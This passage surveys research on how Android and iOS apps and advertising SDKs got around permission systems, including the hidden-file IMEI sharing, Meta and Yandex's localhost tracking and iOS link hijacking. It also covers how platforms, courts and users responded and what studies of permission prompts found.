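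In a later magazine article, Reardon and colleagues wrote that they had assumed Android's permission system was sound and expected the comparison with permissions to reveal only bugs in their own software. They did find some bugs. Their laboratory was in Berkeley, where phone numbers begin with 510, and for a while their program mistook ordinary timestamps for the phone's number. Seventy apps also seemed to send the phone's location without permission, but most were repeating an estimate that an advertising company had sent them.

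At most 61 apps appear in the "observed" column, fewer than one in a thousand of those tested. That is a minimum, because random tapping rarely gets past a login screen and some apps refuse to communicate when anyone intercepts their traffic. The study also covered only identifiers and location, not contacts or text messages. After publication, the researchers realised that Android 6 gives every app a dummy network address, even an app with the permission, so all 711 apps that had sent the phone's real address must have got it from the kernel. The study had counted only the 42 that lacked the permission.

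### The number in the hidden file

Advertisers value the IMEI because the owner can't easily change it. Android gives each phone a separate advertising ID that the owner can reset, but a company that also holds the IMEI can connect the new ID to the old one. Android apps at the time needed permission to read the phone's state before they could obtain the IMEI.

Salmonads, a Chinese company that provides advertising and analytics to app developers, got round this with its SDK. In apps that had the permission, the SDK read the IMEI and wrote it to a hidden file in shared storage, where copies of the SDK in apps without the permission read it. Baidu's map SDK did the same with a different file. The researchers confirmed this by putting made-up values in the files, which the SDKs then sent to their companies' servers.

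The two apps didn't have to run at the same time, whereas Soundcomber's did when they signalled through the volume setting. The researchers tested apps one by one and uninstalled each afterwards, so the IMEI had presumably stayed in the file since an earlier test. Deleting the app that had permission would not have deleted the IMEI from the file.

Five apps sent the IMEI to Salmonads without permission, and a sixth contained the same code but had the permission. The six apps had at least 17.6 million installations in total. Eight apps, including the guide to Hong Kong Disneyland, sent the IMEI to Baidu without permission. Another 145 contained Baidu's code, including Samsung's health app and web browser, each with more than 500 million installations. Of the 153 apps with Baidu's code, 133 had the permission and could write the file. The other 20 could get the IMEI only by reading the file,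 which worked only on phones where one of the 133 had already written it. Those 20 apps had at least 700 million installations in total.

As with MoPlus, another Baidu library, the developers of the host apps may not have known what the SDK was doing. Baidu encrypted the file containing the IMEI, but every copy of the SDK contained the same key, so any app whose developer had extracted the key could also read the IMEI.

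### Covert channels and side channels

The hidden file is a covert channel between two cooperating apps. The other three methods are side channels, in which a single app reaches protected data by a route that the permission check doesn't cover.

An operating system can close a side channel by adding the missing check, but no check was missing in the shared-storage case. The first app had permission to read the IMEI, and both apps were allowed to use shared storage.

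Apps can use side channels by accident. The photo app Shutterfly read location from the pictures its users uploaded, and although its code deliberately copied out the coordinates, Reardon and colleagues allowed that the company might not have meant to evade the permission. They found it harder to imagine an innocent explanation for OpenX, an advertising company. Its SDK first asked Android for the address of the Wi-Fi router, which can reveal a phone's location because companies keep maps of routers. It read the same address from the unprotected file only if Android refused, so OpenX could still receive the address when a user had understood the permission and refused it.

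### What Google and the regulators did

The researchers told Google about the router address in September 2018. Google paid them a reward and announced fixes in Android 10 for many of the problems. That version stopped giving ordinary apps the IMEI, so they could no longer leave it in shared storage for other apps to read. Android 10 and 11 also began to keep apps out of one another's files in shared storage, and neither change added a prompt for the user.

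The fixes reached only people whose phones could run the new version. Reardon and colleagues objected that this made privacy a luxury and asked Google to repair all supported versions, as it does for security flaws.

The researchers also reported their findings to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC had already acted against similar conduct in 2016, when the advertising network InMobi paid about a million dollars to settle charges that it had used Wi-Fi router addresses to track people's locations without permission. The FTC treats collecting data in a way that misleads users as a deceptive practice, so it can pursue a company whether or not Android had a technical barrier.

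### A web page that talks to an app

In 2025 another team found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the Russian technology company Yandex had used a channel between the web browser and apps on the same phone. The researchers announced it on 3 June on a web page titled *Disclosure*, where they wrote that it potentially affected billions of Android users. Vlummens, Girish and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Bridges to Self*.

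The channel relied on localhost, a network address that always means "this device". A program can listen for connections on a numbered port, and other programs on the same device can reach it through localhost. Web developers use localhost to test their sites, and some apps use it to complete a login. On Android, an app needed only internet access, a normal permission, to listen on a port. The major browsers let web pages connect to localhost in at least some ways.

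In its last established form, Meta's version worked like this:

1. The user opened the Facebook or Instagram app and then switched to something else. The app stayed active in the background and listened on a small range of ports.
2. The user visited a website that contained Meta Pixel, a piece of advertising code that Meta supplies to site owners.
3. The Pixel created a cookie, a value stored in the browser to recognise it on later visits to that site. It sent the cookie to Meta with the address of the page and actions such as a purchase.
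4. The Pixel also sent the cookie through localhost to the listening app.
5. The app sent the cookie on to Meta.

Meta thus received the same cookie twice, once with a record of the web visit and once from an app where the user was logged in. It could match the two and learn which account holder had visited the page. As with the shared advertising libraries that Taylor and colleagues studied, the matching would happen on the company's server, where the researchers could not observe it.

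The cookie belonged to a single website, so by itself it could not be used to track anyone from site to site. A user who cleared the browser's cookies or opened a private window received a new cookie, but the app could link it to the same account. The method also worked when the user had a VPN, which hides a phone's internet address from websites, and across the barrier Android puts between work and personal profiles.

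Yandex sent data in the opposite direction. The code on the web page contacted the app, the app replied with the phone's advertising ID and other identifiers, and the page forwarded them to Yandex.

| | Meta | Yandex |
|---|---|---|
| First trace in web archives | September 2024 | February 2017 |
| Apps that listened | Facebook, Instagram | Several, including Yandex Maps, Search and Browser |
| What crossed localhost | The browser's cookie, from page to app | The phone's identifiers, from app to page |
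| Who sent it to the company | The app | The code on the page |
| Sites using it among the top 100,000, visited from the US in April 2025 | About 17,200 | About 1,300 |

The site figures show where the code tried to make contact, which could succeed only if the visitor had one of the apps. The researchers also revisited the sites with a crawler that ignored every cookie notice, to see whether the code waited for consent. On visits from the EU, Meta's code still contacted localhost on 75.8 per cent of sites and Yandex's on 84.4 per cent.

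Localhost is a far more practical channel between a web page and an app than the one Marforio and colleagues had built in the laboratory from changes in processor load. It also leaked data, because the browser's request in Yandex's version, and in Meta's earliest one, included the name of the website. The researchers built a test app, unconnected to either company, that listened on the same ports and collected part of the user's browsing history.

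### Why nobody noticed for years

The Yandex channel was already in use by 2019, but a test that ran each app alone for ten minutes could not have revealed it. Yandex's apps waited about three days before listening, and Meta's apps started listening only after the user moved them to the background. Both channels also needed a browser open on a suitable page.

There are too many combinations of apps and websites to test them all, just as there are too many pairs of apps. Vlummens and colleagues instead visited 100,000 sites, noted which ones tried to reach localhost, and then ran the apps likely to be involved alongside those sites. Yandex made this harder by disguising its code and using a web address that looked remote but pointed back to the phone.

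Some web developers noticed Meta's version and asked on Meta's forum in September 2024 why the Pixel was contacting localhost, but nobody answered. Two months later, Meta began using WebRTC, a browser technology for video calls, whose traffic does not appear in the tools web developers normally use. The researchers suspect this is why the questions stopped.

### What the companies replied

Both companies stopped on the day of the disclosure. PPC Land (2025) reported that by 7:45 a.m. Central European time that day, the Pixel had stopped contacting localhost and Meta had removed almost all of the code responsible. An updated report by Android Authority (2025) includes a company statement that it was in communication with Google to ensure "full compliance with their app store policies".

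Android users sued Meta the same day, and Google later joined it as a defendant. Meta's main defence is that users consented. According to Legal Newsline's *Meta, Google can’t pull plug on class action over Android pixel trackers*, Meta pointed to the notice in its privacy policy that business partners may share information from cookies on their own sites, whether or not the person is logged in. Meta argued in a later motion that the plaintiffs had "consented to the very matching they now complain about", as quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Battles Android Users Over 'Secret' Tracking* (2026).

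The dispute is about what a person agrees to by accepting a general statement about matching. Vlummens and colleagues found no mention of the localhost method in either company's public documents, and argue that nobody could have given informed consent to it under European data protection law. Judge Rita Lin took a similar view of the American claims on 11 May 2026, when she rejected most of Meta's and Google's requests to dismiss the case. Information Age's *Meta faces court over Android tracking claims* quotes her distinguishing between using a known function in an unexpected way and using "subterfuge to exploit design flaws that are not broadly known". She dismissed two claims against Meta and one against Google, but let the plaintiffs argue that Google had been negligent in giving Android an "overly permissive" design.

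Meta asked for permission to appeal in June. On 2 November, Lin again refused to dismiss the case (Konnath, 2026, *Meta Can't Shake Android Users' Browsing-Profile Claims*). As of 2 December, the court had not certified a class (Levine, 2026, *Meta Android Localhost Tracking Lawsuit Moves Forward*). So far, the court has decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a case.

### What browsers changed

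The researchers had told Google's Android and Chrome teams privately in March 2025 and other browser makers over the next two months. Chrome's engineers first announced that they would disable the WebRTC technique Meta relied on. A few weeks later the Pixel began using a different part of WebRTC on new ports, although Meta's apps were not yet listening there when the practice ended. Chrome then blocked the ports both companies had used. This was a stopgap, because Yandex's apps fetched their port numbers from a server, so Yandex could have changed the ports without updating the apps.

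As a longer-term fix, Chrome now requires websites to get the user's permission before connecting to localhost or other devices on the local network, starting with version 142, released in October 2025. An earlier plan of this kind had stalled because it caused trouble for too many websites, according to PC Perspective's *Meta Quickly About Faces And The Pixel Script No Longer Abuses Privacy* (2025). Chrome didn't block all local connections because some sites have good reasons to make them.

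The prompt is a limited defence against tracking. People may not understand it, since few have heard of the part of the network it asks about, and its wording has already drawn complaints. In January 2026 it covered ordinary web requests, but its coverage of WebRTC was still experimental and off by default, so the prompt alone would not have stopped Meta's last working method. The researchers also found other ways around the prompt and reported them to the people writing the standard, but saw no sign that anyone was using them. At that point Firefox had the feature only in a test version, and Safari's developers had said they intended to add it.

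### What Android changed

Google addressed the other end of the channel in Android 17, released in June 2026. The Android Developers documentation describes a new install-time permission for communication over localhost between apps or between profiles, which Android had "previously implicitly allowed". Users see no run-time prompt. According to VentralDigital's *Inter Profile Sharing*, the developer of an app that used localhost to move information between profiles found the route closed by default and now offers users a separate tool to grant the permission.

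The restriction applies only to apps that target Android 17 or later, so a company can delay it by continuing to target an older version. CommonsWare's *Random Musings on the Android 17 Beta 1* (2026) predicted that targeting Android 17 would become compulsory about a year after release. After that, the permission's effect depends on which apps Google allows to hold it. If any app could get it by listing it in the manifest, Facebook could too, and the main gain would be that reviewers could see the request.

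Vlummens and colleagues had urged platforms to treat localhost separately from the home network, because a single prompt for both would confuse people. Android 17 separates them, and access to other devices, such as a printer or a television, has its own run-time permission. Android Developers' *Local network permission* also describes an alternative in which Android displays a list of devices, the user picks one, and the app can connect to it without the wider permission. This resembles the design Hardy preferred for his compiler, except that it applies to a device rather than a file.

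## Cross-app access on iOS

From the start, Apple gave iPhone apps fewer channels to one another than Android apps had. Android began with open channels between apps, which Google has since been closing or restricting. Researchers have still found ways for one iOS app to obtain another's data, though they have examined far fewer apps on iOS than on Android.

Apple's staff review each app before it enters the store. *Unauthorized Cross-App Resource Access on MAC OS X and iOS* (Xing, Bai and colleagues, 2015) reports that this took more than a week at the time. Developers declare the sensitive functions their apps need, and reviewers decide whether to allow them. For some functions, such as location and the camera, the phone also asks the user while the app is running. In 2011, iPhones asked only about location, though a settings page showed which apps had used it in the past 24 hours and let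 the owner withdraw permission (Au and colleagues). By 2014, according to *Privacy Leakage in Mobile Computing* (2014), iPhones asked before an app could read personal data. Users could refuse one request and keep using the app, a choice Android did not offer until version 6.0.

### How iPhone apps can share data

iOS keeps each app's files in a private directory with a randomly generated name. Apps can still exchange data through several official channels:

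- Apps by the same developer can share a storage area, which Apple calls an app group.
- They can also share items in the keychain, where apps keep passwords and login tokens. A Mac app could open a keychain item to another developer's app, but iOS had no such option when Xing and colleagues compared the two systems.
- An app can claim a type of custom link. Links that begin with "yelp:", for example, open the Yelp app, and the rest of the link can tell Yelp to search for coffee nearby.
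- The clipboard carries whatever the user copies from one app to another.

If one developer published both the organiser and the weather app, the apps could pass the address book through shared storage without a covert channel. However, Apple would know that both apps came from the same developer, so a reviewer could consider them together.

Two colluding developers would have fewer options on iOS. A custom link can carry a phone number from the organiser to the weather app, but it also opens the weather app on screen, and the user may wonder why.

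### The 2015 study of Macs and iPhones

Xing and colleagues tested whether a sandboxed app could access other apps' data on Apple's systems. They analyzed 1,612 free Mac apps and 200 popular iPhone apps with a scanner they wrote, then tried to exploit a random sample of 20 apps for each weakness.

| What a malicious app could do | System | Apps using the feature | Apps the scanner flagged | Exploitable in the sample |
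|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick an app into saving a password in a keychain item the attacker controls | macOS | 198 of 1,612 | 198 of 198 | 18 of 20 |
| Read another app's private files by reusing its identifier | macOS | 468 of 1,612 | 468 of 468 | 20 of 20 |
| Impersonate an app on a message channel found only on Macs | macOS | 58 of 1,612 | 58 of 58 | 20 of 20 |
| Take over another app's custom links | macOS | 982 of 1,612 | 132 of 200 analyzed | 20 of 20 |
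| Take over another app's custom links | iOS | 138 of 200 | 106 of 138 | 20 of 20 |

The study found that more than 88.6 per cent of the apps using these features were exposed, but that figure combines the two systems and mostly describes Macs. On iPhones, 77 per cent of the apps that opened custom links were exposed, or 53 per cent of the whole iPhone sample. The other 32 apps that opened custom links were not necessarily safe, since some were too complicated for the scanner to analyze.

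The keychain and private-file weaknesses did not exist on iOS, which Xing and colleagues attributed to Apple leaving out the sharing features that caused them. They expected demand for such features to grow as iPhone apps became more complicated. They also found that a malicious program could take over the local connection between a browser extension and an app, and wrote that the attack also worked on iOS. iMore's *Apple comments on XARA exploits, and what you need to know* pointed out that their paper gave no iOS example.

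### How an app could take over a link

When two Android apps claimed the same link, the phone prompted the user to choose one. iOS showed no prompt and usually opened the link in the app that had claimed it most recently. A malicious app could therefore take over a link even if the user had installed the genuine app long before.

Xing and colleagues demonstrated this with Pinterest, which let people log in through Facebook. Once the user agreed, the Facebook app used a custom link to send Pinterest a login token, which gives access to the account. The researchers' app had claimed Pinterest's link, so it received the token instead. It then passed the token on to Pinterest, and the login finished as usual.

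The attack worked even though the user had agreed to share data only with Pinterest and Facebook had tried to send it only there. Bosu and colleagues later advised Android developers to name the receiving app, but an iPhone developer using custom links could not do this, because a link identified only a type of request and iOS decided which app handled it. iOS also had no function that let an app check who owned a link. The scanner therefore had no security check to look for on iOS, and in practice it flagged apps that opened links anyone could claim.

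An app that received a link could find out which app had sent it. Pinterest could have used this to detect that its token had come from an unexpected app, but none of the apps the researchers scanned checked the sender.

### Review and Apple's response

Apple approved all the researchers' test apps, and the researchers withdrew them immediately afterward. iMore argued that this was not a failure of iOS review, because any app may claim a link and reviewers had nothing unusual to catch. That is fair for a review that considers one app at a time. The claim was dangerous only because another app used the same link, so reviewers would have had to compare the two apps to notice the danger. Xing and colleagues found that Apple did not check for duplicate claims. Such a check would have revealed the conflict but, as they acknowledged, Apple would not necessarily have known which app was entitled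 to the link.

iMore also called link hijacking a poor development practice more than a flaw in iOS, since careful developers already avoided sending secrets this way. But it acknowledged that Apple offered no official, secure alternative, which supports the researchers' view that Apple shared the responsibility.

The researchers reported the keychain weakness to Apple in October 2014, and Apple asked for six months to fix it. When they published in June 2015, Apple told iMore that it had just changed its servers to protect app data and keep apps with faulty sandbox settings out of the Mac store, and that more fixes were coming. In the security notes for iOS 9, released on 16 September 2015, Apple (2015) credited Xing's team, among others, and said it had "mitigated" the interception of links by showing a dialog the first time a link was used.

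The dialog gave users a chance to notice the wrong app, but it did not determine which app owned a link. Four years later, Bisson (2019) reported a finding by the security company Trend Micro that several apps could still claim the same link. In Trend Micro's example, an attacker could obtain a login token for the messaging service WeChat and use it to log in to the victim's account with the retailer Suning.

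Custom links had also let apps check which other apps were installed, by asking iOS whether any app could open a particular link. iOS 9 restricted this too, according to Use Your Loaf's *Querying URL Schemes with canOpenURL*.

### The clipboard: from free access to a prompt

Apple also let apps use the clipboard freely at first. Because iOS limited access to the phone's own identifying numbers, advertising and analytics companies created their own identifiers and used the clipboard to share them between apps. *MobileAppScrutinator* (2016) tested 140 iOS apps and found that in 63 of them, a third-party library had created at least one clipboard entry. The same library in another app could look up the entry by name, even after the phone restarted. On Android, SDKs used hidden files in shared storage for the same purpose.

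Mysk's *Popular iPhone and iPad Apps Snooping on the Pasteboard* (March 2020) reported that iOS apps still had unrestricted access to the general clipboard, which people use to copy and paste. Many popular apps read it every time the user opened them, and it could have contained a password.

Three months later, Apple released a test version of iOS 14, which showed a banner whenever an app read the clipboard. Testers then discovered how common the practice was, according to Schneier on Security's *iPhone Apps Stealing Clipboard Data* (2020), which named LinkedIn and Reddit among the apps. The banner did not let users block the app, as *A Small Leak Will Sink Many Ships* (2022) observed. Even so, by August Mysk had crossed a number of apps off its list because they had stopped, probably in response to the publicity.

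*A Small Leak* studied mini programs, which are small programs that run inside a larger app such as WeChat. On iOS, the banner appeared when a mini program read the clipboard, whichever host app it ran in. On the Android phones tested, six of the eight host apps showed no notice. A notice built into the operating system appears even if the host app's developer has not added one.

Apple replaced the notice with a prompt in iOS 16, released in September 2022. According to Apple's *UIPasteControl*, an app's code now needs the user's approval to read the clipboard, unless the user taps a paste button supplied by Apple. MacRumors' *iOS 16.1 Introduces New Copy-and-Paste Permission Settings on Per-App Basis* (2022) reports that choosing "Paste" from the usual menu also avoids the prompt. The tap shows which data the user wants to move and gives the app the right to read it, as in the design Hardy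 preferred for his compiler.

9to5Mac called the iOS paste prompt a terrible feature and quoted an example, "Messages would like to paste from Safari." Unlike most permission prompts, it names both the app receiving the data and the app the data comes from. Felt and colleagues had proposed a similar prompt for Android.

After complaints like this, Apple added a per-app setting in iOS 16.1 to allow or deny pasting from other apps. A user who chooses "Allow" sees no more prompts for that app, whichever app the data comes from. This saves effort, but it goes back to giving one app a standing permission instead of asking about the two apps involved.

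### What happens when users refuse tracking

In April 2021, iOS 14.5 introduced App Tracking Transparency, which requires an app to ask before it tracks the user across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt addresses the way companies combine data, which Taylor and colleagues had described for libraries on Android. If the user refuses, iOS withholds the advertising identifier, a number that is the same in every app and lets companies match their records. Apple's rules also forbid the app from identifying the phone by other means. Early estimates of the share of users who refused ranged from 60 to 95 per cent.

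Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, compared two versions of each of 1,685 free iPhone apps, one from before iOS 14 and one updated under the new rules. They ran each version for 30 seconds without touching it and recorded what it sent. For the newer versions, they set the phone to refuse tracking for every app.

Before the change, 26 per cent of the apps sent the advertising identifier over the internet. Afterwards none did, so iOS enforced that part of the refusal completely. Other measures hardly improved:

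- The average number of tracking libraries per app went from 3.7 to 3.6.
- The average number of tracking addresses an app contacted when it first started rose from 4.0 to 4.7.
- The share of apps that sent out the phone's model rose from 60.2 to 74.5 per cent, and the share that sent the version of iOS rose from 79.9 to 86.9 per cent.

Apps have ordinary uses for details such as a phone's model, but a company can combine enough of these details to recognise a particular phone, which is called fingerprinting. Kollnig and colleagues found nine apps doing something close to this. The apps sent device information to Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, and Umeng's server returned an identifier that the apps could share. The users had refused tracking, and Apple's rules prohibit the method.

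The nine apps make up about 0.5% of the sample. This is a minimum, because the researchers detected this case only because the server sent the identifier back to the phone. A large company can match records on its own servers, using IP addresses or an account that a person uses to log in to several apps. The study found that large companies still received the data needed for this matching, but it did not measure how often they did it.

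The researchers reported the nine apps to Apple in November 2021, and Apple promised to investigate. In February 2022, some apps were still fetching the identifier. Others contacted a new Umeng address and exchanged messages of about the same size as before, but with extra encryption that hid their contents. The researchers tried about ten apps on iOS 15 or later and did not see the behaviour, but the test was too small to show that Apple had fixed the problem.

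Apple's definition of tracking covers linking an app's data with data from other companies' apps and websites, so Apple's own records of what people do in its store fall outside it. Leith (2026), in *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store*, measured the data the store sent from an iPhone in Ireland. The data included the apps and adverts a user viewed, the buttons they pressed and their searches, along with identifiers for the person and the device. Searches about diabetes, skin cancer or gay dating brought up adverts chosen to match, although the test user had turned off personalised ads. The store still worked when Leith blocked these reports, so he concluded that it did not need them.

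These adverts matched the search the user had just typed, and Leith's tests do not show Apple combining data from several developers' apps. But Apple can see what a person looks for across the whole store, and the tracking prompt does not let users control that.

Since December 2020, Apple has also required developers to publish a privacy label listing the data their apps collect. Kollnig and colleagues found that 22.2 per cent of the updated apps were labelled as collecting no data, yet 80.2 per cent of those contained a tracking library. iOS 15.2 added the App Privacy Report, which *A Big Step Forward?* (2025) describes as more direct than the labels because the phone records how apps behave. The report informs users after an app has acted, as the clipboard banner did.

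### Why the evidence on iOS is thinner

The difference in scale between the iOS and Android studies is large.

| Study | System | Apps | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | iOS | 200 | Read the code |
| *MobileAppScrutinator* | iOS | 140 | Ran the apps |
| Kollnig and colleagues | iOS | 1,685, in two versions each | Read the code and ran each version for 30 seconds |
| Bosu and colleagues | Android | 110,150 | Read the code |
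| Reardon and colleagues | Android | 88,113 | Ran each version for 10 minutes with simulated taps |

Apple encrypts every app in its store, whereas Google encrypts only paid apps. Researchers who want to read an iPhone app's code must decrypt it first, which can put them in a grey area of copyright law. Kollnig and colleagues avoided this by doing part of the analysis on the phone. They described their previous study as the first large-scale study of privacy in iOS apps since 2013.

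Testing apps as they run is also harder on iOS. Apple's restrictions have held back tools that tap through apps automatically, like the one Reardon and colleagues used on Android, which is why Kollnig and colleagues did not interact with the apps they ran. To read encrypted traffic, researchers usually have to jailbreak the phone, which means exploiting a flaw to remove Apple's restrictions. Leith used an iPhone 8 for his 2026 study because phones of that generation have a flaw that Apple cannot patch. The newest system he could test on it was iOS 16.7.11, which is much older than the one on current iPhones.

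The lack of a known iOS case like MoPlus is therefore weak evidence that none exists. None of the three iOS studies in the table searched for colluding pairs of apps or measured covert channels such as processor timing, which depend on apps sharing hardware, as apps on iPhones do.

The difference in design between iOS and Android is firmer evidence than the difference in known cases. An iPhone app cannot leave a file in storage open to every developer's apps, so the method Salmonads used on Android would not work there in the same form. Xing and colleagues' comparison of Macs with iPhones supports the same conclusion. However, having fewer channels between apps does not stop libraries from combining data on a company's server.

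## How people answered permission prompts on phones

Apple's paste prompt, like Android's prompts for camera or contacts access, protects people only if they notice it, understand it and answer as they wish. In 2011, when Android still requested all permissions at installation, researchers began measuring whether people do this. Their main studies looked at single requests, so they give only indirect evidence of how well people could have judged two permissions together.

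### The installation screen

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) combined a survey of 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps, with a laboratory study. In the laboratory study, the researchers watched 25 people install apps on their own phones, without telling them that the study was about security.

In the survey, 17.5 per cent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory, 4 of 24 people (17 per cent) looked at them while choosing an app for shopping coupons. Ten others knew the list existed but ignored it, and the remaining ten had never noticed it. The laboratory figure is uncertain because the group was small, but it doesn't depend on people's memory or honesty, and it is close to the survey figure.

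The survey also asked each person three questions, drawn from a set of 11, about what a permission allowed. Only 8 of 302 people got all three right. An answer counted as wrong if it missed one correct option. But 53 per cent of answers included at least one correct option, so many people had a partial idea of what they were accepting.

People who only partly understand permissions are poorly placed to judge a combination of them. Of the 109 people asked about internet access, 45 knew that it let an app send information to its company's server. Of the 86 asked about contacts, 52 knew that the permission let an app read the contact list. If knowing one fact were independent of knowing the other, about a quarter of users (0.41 × 0.60) would have known both about the imaginary organiser app. The real share was probably higher, because someone who understands one permission is more likely to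 understand another. Those people would still have had to connect the two facts to see that the app could send their contacts to the company.

In the laboratory, the researchers asked each person whether an app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. To answer "no", a user has to know that Android has a separate permission for sending texts and that the app lacks it. One participant wrongly concluded that access to personal information, phone calls and the network would together let the app send a text, but judging a real combination takes the same kind of reasoning.

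Android's wording added to the confusion. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty people knew that it let an app make calls, and 27 thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card.

More than half of the survey respondents said they had decided against an app because of its permissions. When the researchers asked 25 laboratory participants for details, 5 could describe such a case, and 2 of those 5 understood few or none of the permissions they read. Only 2 of the 25 paid attention to permissions, understood them fairly well and had acted on them.

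Felt and colleagues thought that a small group of careful users might be enough if they warned everyone else in their reviews, and six of the 25 had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. Such warnings could work against a single app that requests too many permissions, but a reviewer of the organiser has no reason to mention a weather app by another developer.

The researchers also recommended showing fewer warnings and describing risks instead of technical resources, such as replacing "full Internet access" with "use your data plan". The new wording is easier to understand, but it covers only the effect on the user's phone bill, not the app's ability to send data off the phone. They advised against letting users refuse individual permissions until people understood permissions better. Google introduced individual refusal three years later.

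### What apps did out of sight

The case for run-time prompts assumes that the user can see what the app is doing. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) tested how often that was true. They gave 36 people modified Android phones that recorded every use of a protected resource, and the participants used them as their own for a week.

The phones logged 27 million requests. In 75 per cent of them, the user had no sign that the app was running, and in 60 per cent the screen was off. Most requests were harmless, and the most common was a check on whether the phone had a network connection. The researchers therefore looked separately at requests for location, text messages and browser history. Apps made these 213 times an hour per person, or about once every 17 seconds, which is too often for any system to ask the user each time. About 44 per cent of these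 requests exposed data.

Android showed an icon when an app used GPS, but apps could also work out the phone's position from mobile masts, nearby Wi-Fi networks or a stored earlier reading. The icon appeared for 0.04 per cent of location requests.

At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a request, and asked whether they would have blocked the request. Participants wanted to block 149 of 423 requests, or 35 per cent. They wanted to block 29 per cent of requests made when the app was visible and 43 per cent of those made when it was not. For about half of the requests they wanted to block, they thought the app didn't need the data for what it did.

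The researchers then compared cases in which one person had judged the same app and the same permission more than once. The first answer matched the later ones only 51.3 per cent of the time. If the phone asked separately about use while the app was visible and use while it was not, the match rose to 83.5 per cent. Someone who lets a map app find their position while they are looking at the map may not want it to do so while the phone is in their pocket, but with a single prompt the first answer covers both.

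Re-delegation exploits the same gap. If the organiser looks up a contact at the weather app's request, it uses a permission the user granted while looking at the organiser.

### Predicting the answer instead of asking

If people's answers depend on circumstances and nobody can answer every 17 seconds, a program might learn to answer for them. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, tried this with 131 people who used modified phones for an average of 32 days. At most once a day, the phone asked the user whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. Participants refused 60 per cent of the 4,224 requests they saw.

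The researchers used these answers to score different ways of deciding. Consent at installation, which allowed everything afterwards, matched what the typical (median) participant wanted 25 per cent of the time. Asking once for each app and permission, as Android 6.0 does, matched 84.6 per cent of the time. Their model reached 96.8 per cent. It worked as follows:

1. It began with a model trained on other people's answers.
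2. It asked the new user the ordinary first-use questions, up to 12 of them.
3. For each later request, it considered the type of permission, whether the app was visible, which app was on the screen, and how often this user had refused in similar circumstances.
4. It allowed or refused the request. Where its confidence was low, the phone could ask the user instead.

The overall figures combine two very different groups of participants. About 53 per cent allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, so almost any method could predict their decisions after a few answers. The other 47 per cent varied their answers with the situation. For them, asking once predicted decisions correctly 64.5 per cent of the time. The model cut the error rate for this group by 43 per cent, which would put its accuracy at about 80 per cent.

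The 84.6 per cent for asking once looks far better than the 51.3 per cent of 2015, partly because the later study took the median across people, many of whom always gave the same answer. It also favoured the most frequent requests, and more than half of its questions were about nearby Wi-Fi networks. Wijesekera and colleagues regarded the 84.6 per cent as an upper limit, because real prompts often appear when an app is only checking a setting, and the answer then applies when the app takes data.

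The study's setup limits what the model's result means for security. Participants knew that their answers changed nothing on the phone, so refusing had no consequences for them. The researchers also assumed that no app would try to mislead the model, for example by making its requests while it was visible. Even a perfect model would only reproduce the user's opinion about the organiser reading contacts, which doesn't cover where the contacts may go next.

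*SmarPer* (2017) describes another system that learned from people's decisions. Besides allowing or denying a request, people could give the app less exact data. Participants chose this option for almost a third of decisions, and 73 per cent found it useful. When apps share data, it has an advantage over a plain "allow", because an app that receives only an approximate position cannot pass an exact one to a partner through any channel.

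### What people did when their answers counted

The 2015 and 2017 studies asked people what they would have done, while Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android*, recorded how people answered real prompts on their own phones. Their study app ran for 30 days on the phones of 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, between November 2019 and May 2020. It logged 36,152 decisions, of which 16.7 per cent were refusals.

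That refusal rate is close to the 16 per cent in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), an earlier American study of 157 people by Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues. It is far below the 35 and 60 per cent of the hypothetical studies. A real refusal can stop a feature from working, which gives people a reason to say yes. Real prompts also tend to appear when someone has just tried to use a feature, whereas the hypothetical studies included many background requests that no Android prompt would have shown. The gap therefore does not measure how often people were tricked into agreeing. Some consent was still reluctant, as Bonné's participants said they were comfortable with only 90 per cent of the permissions they granted.

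Several results from Cao and colleagues suggest that people thought about the question:

- They refused 30 per cent of microphone requests but only 12 per cent of storage requests.
- They refused 26.9 per cent of requests they hadn't expected and 12.2 per cent of those they had.
- Their commonest reasons for refusing were that they could allow it later, that they didn't use the feature, or that the app shouldn't need the permission.

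People were usually wrong when they guessed at installation what an app would ask for. For location, they guessed correctly in 20 per cent of cases, predicted a request that never came in 68 per cent, and failed to predict a request that did come in 12 per cent. When a real prompt appeared, they said they had expected it 72 per cent of the time. This is the best evidence for asking when an app uses a permission instead of at installation.

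People refused 7.1 per cent of requests that came with an explanation from the developer and 15.4 per cent of those that did not. The difference remained after Cao and colleagues allowed for country, type of permission and other factors. Only 15 per cent of apps gave a reason. The result is encouraging for developers but less clearly good for users, because a false explanation might work as well as a true one. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of about 83,000 apps, which found that a significant proportion of the explanations were incorrect.

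The participants were probably less cautious than most phone owners, since they had answered an advertisement and agreed to give the study app the accessibility service, a powerful service that the Cloak and Dagger attacks also used. Another 2,207 people joined but left before the 30 days ended. Refusal rates ranged from 12 per cent in the United States to nearly 33 per cent in Hong Kong, so an average is a poor guide to any one country. The rates also cannot show whether people made good decisions, because nobody checked what the apps did with the data.

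### Getting developers to ask for less

Under the run-time model, users could refuse a permission and keep the app, so developers risked losing permissions they had previously received at download. Mayya and Viswanathan (2019), in *Delaying Informed Consent*, describe a three-year window in which developers could choose when to adopt Android 6.0's rules. Those who waited gave up the system's newest features but kept the old blanket consent at download. The new version also spread slowly. In November 2016, more than a year after its release, 24.3 per cent of Android users had version 6.0 or later.

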